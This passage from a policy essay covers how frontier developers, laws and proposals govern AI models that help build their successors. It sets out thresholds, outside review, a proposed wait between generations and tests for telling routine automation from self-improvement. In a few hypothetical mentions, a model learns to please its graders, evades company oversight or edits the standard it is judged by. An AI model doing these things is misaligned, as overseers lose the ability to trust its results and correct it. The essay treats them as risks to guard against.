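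The terms of access also affect how much weight a favourable review deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, readers who see only the reviews a company allowed can't know whether it blocked others. The right to disclose redactions, which METR had in its November work, is therefore valuable.

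### What crossing a threshold triggers

The other leading developers also have thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) each include two.

| Developer and threshold | When a model or company reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its researchers, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger tests of safeguards, published risk reports with outside review |
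| OpenAI, High | The effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Using the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
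| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same kinds of measure, with a higher level of security |

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one of the five that calls for an outright halt, and it is much harder to reach than Anthropic's. A fivefold speed-up is well above any speed-up METR considered likely at Anthropic.

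Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if capabilities outran safety research, partly because it saw little sense in promising this alone while competitors moved ahead quickly. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching the research threshold now commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

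One of the goals, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", applies directly to improvement loops. Anthropic would collect records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflict with its published principles for Claude.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in one case. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The conditions for this promise to apply are demanding, and Anthropic itself judges whether they are met.

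The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits too much for an outside researcher to assess its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version and has 30 days to comment publicly. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, must approve the choice of reviewer. The November 10 declaration was based on future models, so it isn't clear that any existing model counts as having crossed the threshold for this purpose.

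Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and one revision clarified that doubling referred to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic publishes every change, but a threshold that the developer can edit is still weaker than an external rule, for the same reason that a test is weaker when the proposer can edit it.

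### What the law requires for internal models

A developer may complete most of an improvement loop before anyone outside the company can use the model. Most AI rules begin to apply at release, so they may not fully cover a model that is used only to help build its successor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

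The law doesn't require an outsider to check any of this, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. It also doesn't limit how much of its research a company may automate, or require it to wait between models. A developer that honestly describes a weak procedure and follows it may well comply with the law.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. However, they mainly apply to models placed on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. It is debatable how far the Act covers a model that a company uses heavily but never sells. If the company later releases a successor, regulators can ask how it was developed, but by then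 the company will already have used the internal model to develop it.

Almost all other outside checks are voluntary. Companies including Anthropic pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and that most information about the technology's risks still comes from the companies.

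### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making several of these practices mandatory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

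The wait is meant to keep an unnoticed fault from passing from one generation of models to the next. Without it, a new model that has learned to please its graders could start designing its successor's training before anyone has examined the model. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic (about 77 days), so the proposed wait is roughly long enough for one assessment of that size. It leaves little time to fix a serious problem, unless the developer has to extend the wait when evaluators find one.

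The cost to a developer would be smaller than the length of the wait, since the older model could go on helping. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days loses

w(1 − 1/s)

days of work at the new speed. With s = 1.5, a 60-to-90-day wait costs 20 to 30 days. With s = 5, it costs 48 to 72. The rule would therefore slow developers most when their loops were accelerating fastest, which is also when unexamined models would be most dangerous.

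Much depends on what "much stronger" means. If regulators compared each model only with the one before, a developer could release ten internal versions, each 10% better by some measure, and end up 2.6 times ahead without ever having to wait. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, here the last model to complete a full assessment, would prevent this, as it does for small losses behind an automatic gate.

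David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Resident evaluators and formal risk assessments would burden a young company more than a rich one, and a company that already works with METR would have less to change than its rivals. The objection is strongest against rules that cover every developer and much weaker if the rules apply only to those at the frontier. Anthropic says in its own policy that regulators should try to spare smaller firms. A wait before using a much stronger model would also most often delay the developer moving fastest.

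Other critics think that Anthropic asks for too little. Under a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress before Amodei's November essay, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web (October 2026), and Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden state laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and would pause all advanced AI development. They think 90 days of testing can't make it safe to build a system that nobody knows how to control.

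That criticism is hard to answer with the evidence available. Cotra's complaint about missing standards applies fully here, because a wait is useful only if evaluators can detect the problems that matter. If they can't, the rule would delay each generation slightly and then let it through. It would still give outsiders a regular chance to examine new systems, which current law doesn't.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In June, the company had said it would slow down only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*). Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but doesn't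 by itself stop the company from using the model to help build the next one. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

### Telling routine automation from self-improvement

Any such rule has to define when a model is "helping to build" another. Almost every engineer at a frontier company now uses AI, so a literal reading would cover a model that corrects spelling in the documentation. A rule that covered only full automation would apply too late.

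The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has started a programme on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because a model that is harmless in one loop can be dangerous in another.

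If the bug-fixing agent edits its harness every night, a sealed test scores the result, and an engineer can restore any earlier version, the loop is routine automation, even if the agent writes all the code. If a model instead chooses its successor's training tasks, writes the graders and reviews the results, and the successor then does the same, the loop should have much stricter checks, even if it is slower and produces less code. The two loops differ in whether the system can change the standard it is judged by, whether its changes go into a new model's weights, and whether anyone outside the loop can stop and reverse them.

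Anthropic's threshold measures the pace of progress, which does not show how well a loop is controlled. Pace also takes many months to estimate. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not say with confidence whether the pace had doubled. An evaluator could find out much sooner who can edit the graders, by reading the access permissions and trying to change a test. This inspection would also reveal less about how the company trains its models, so the company would have less reason to redact the findings.
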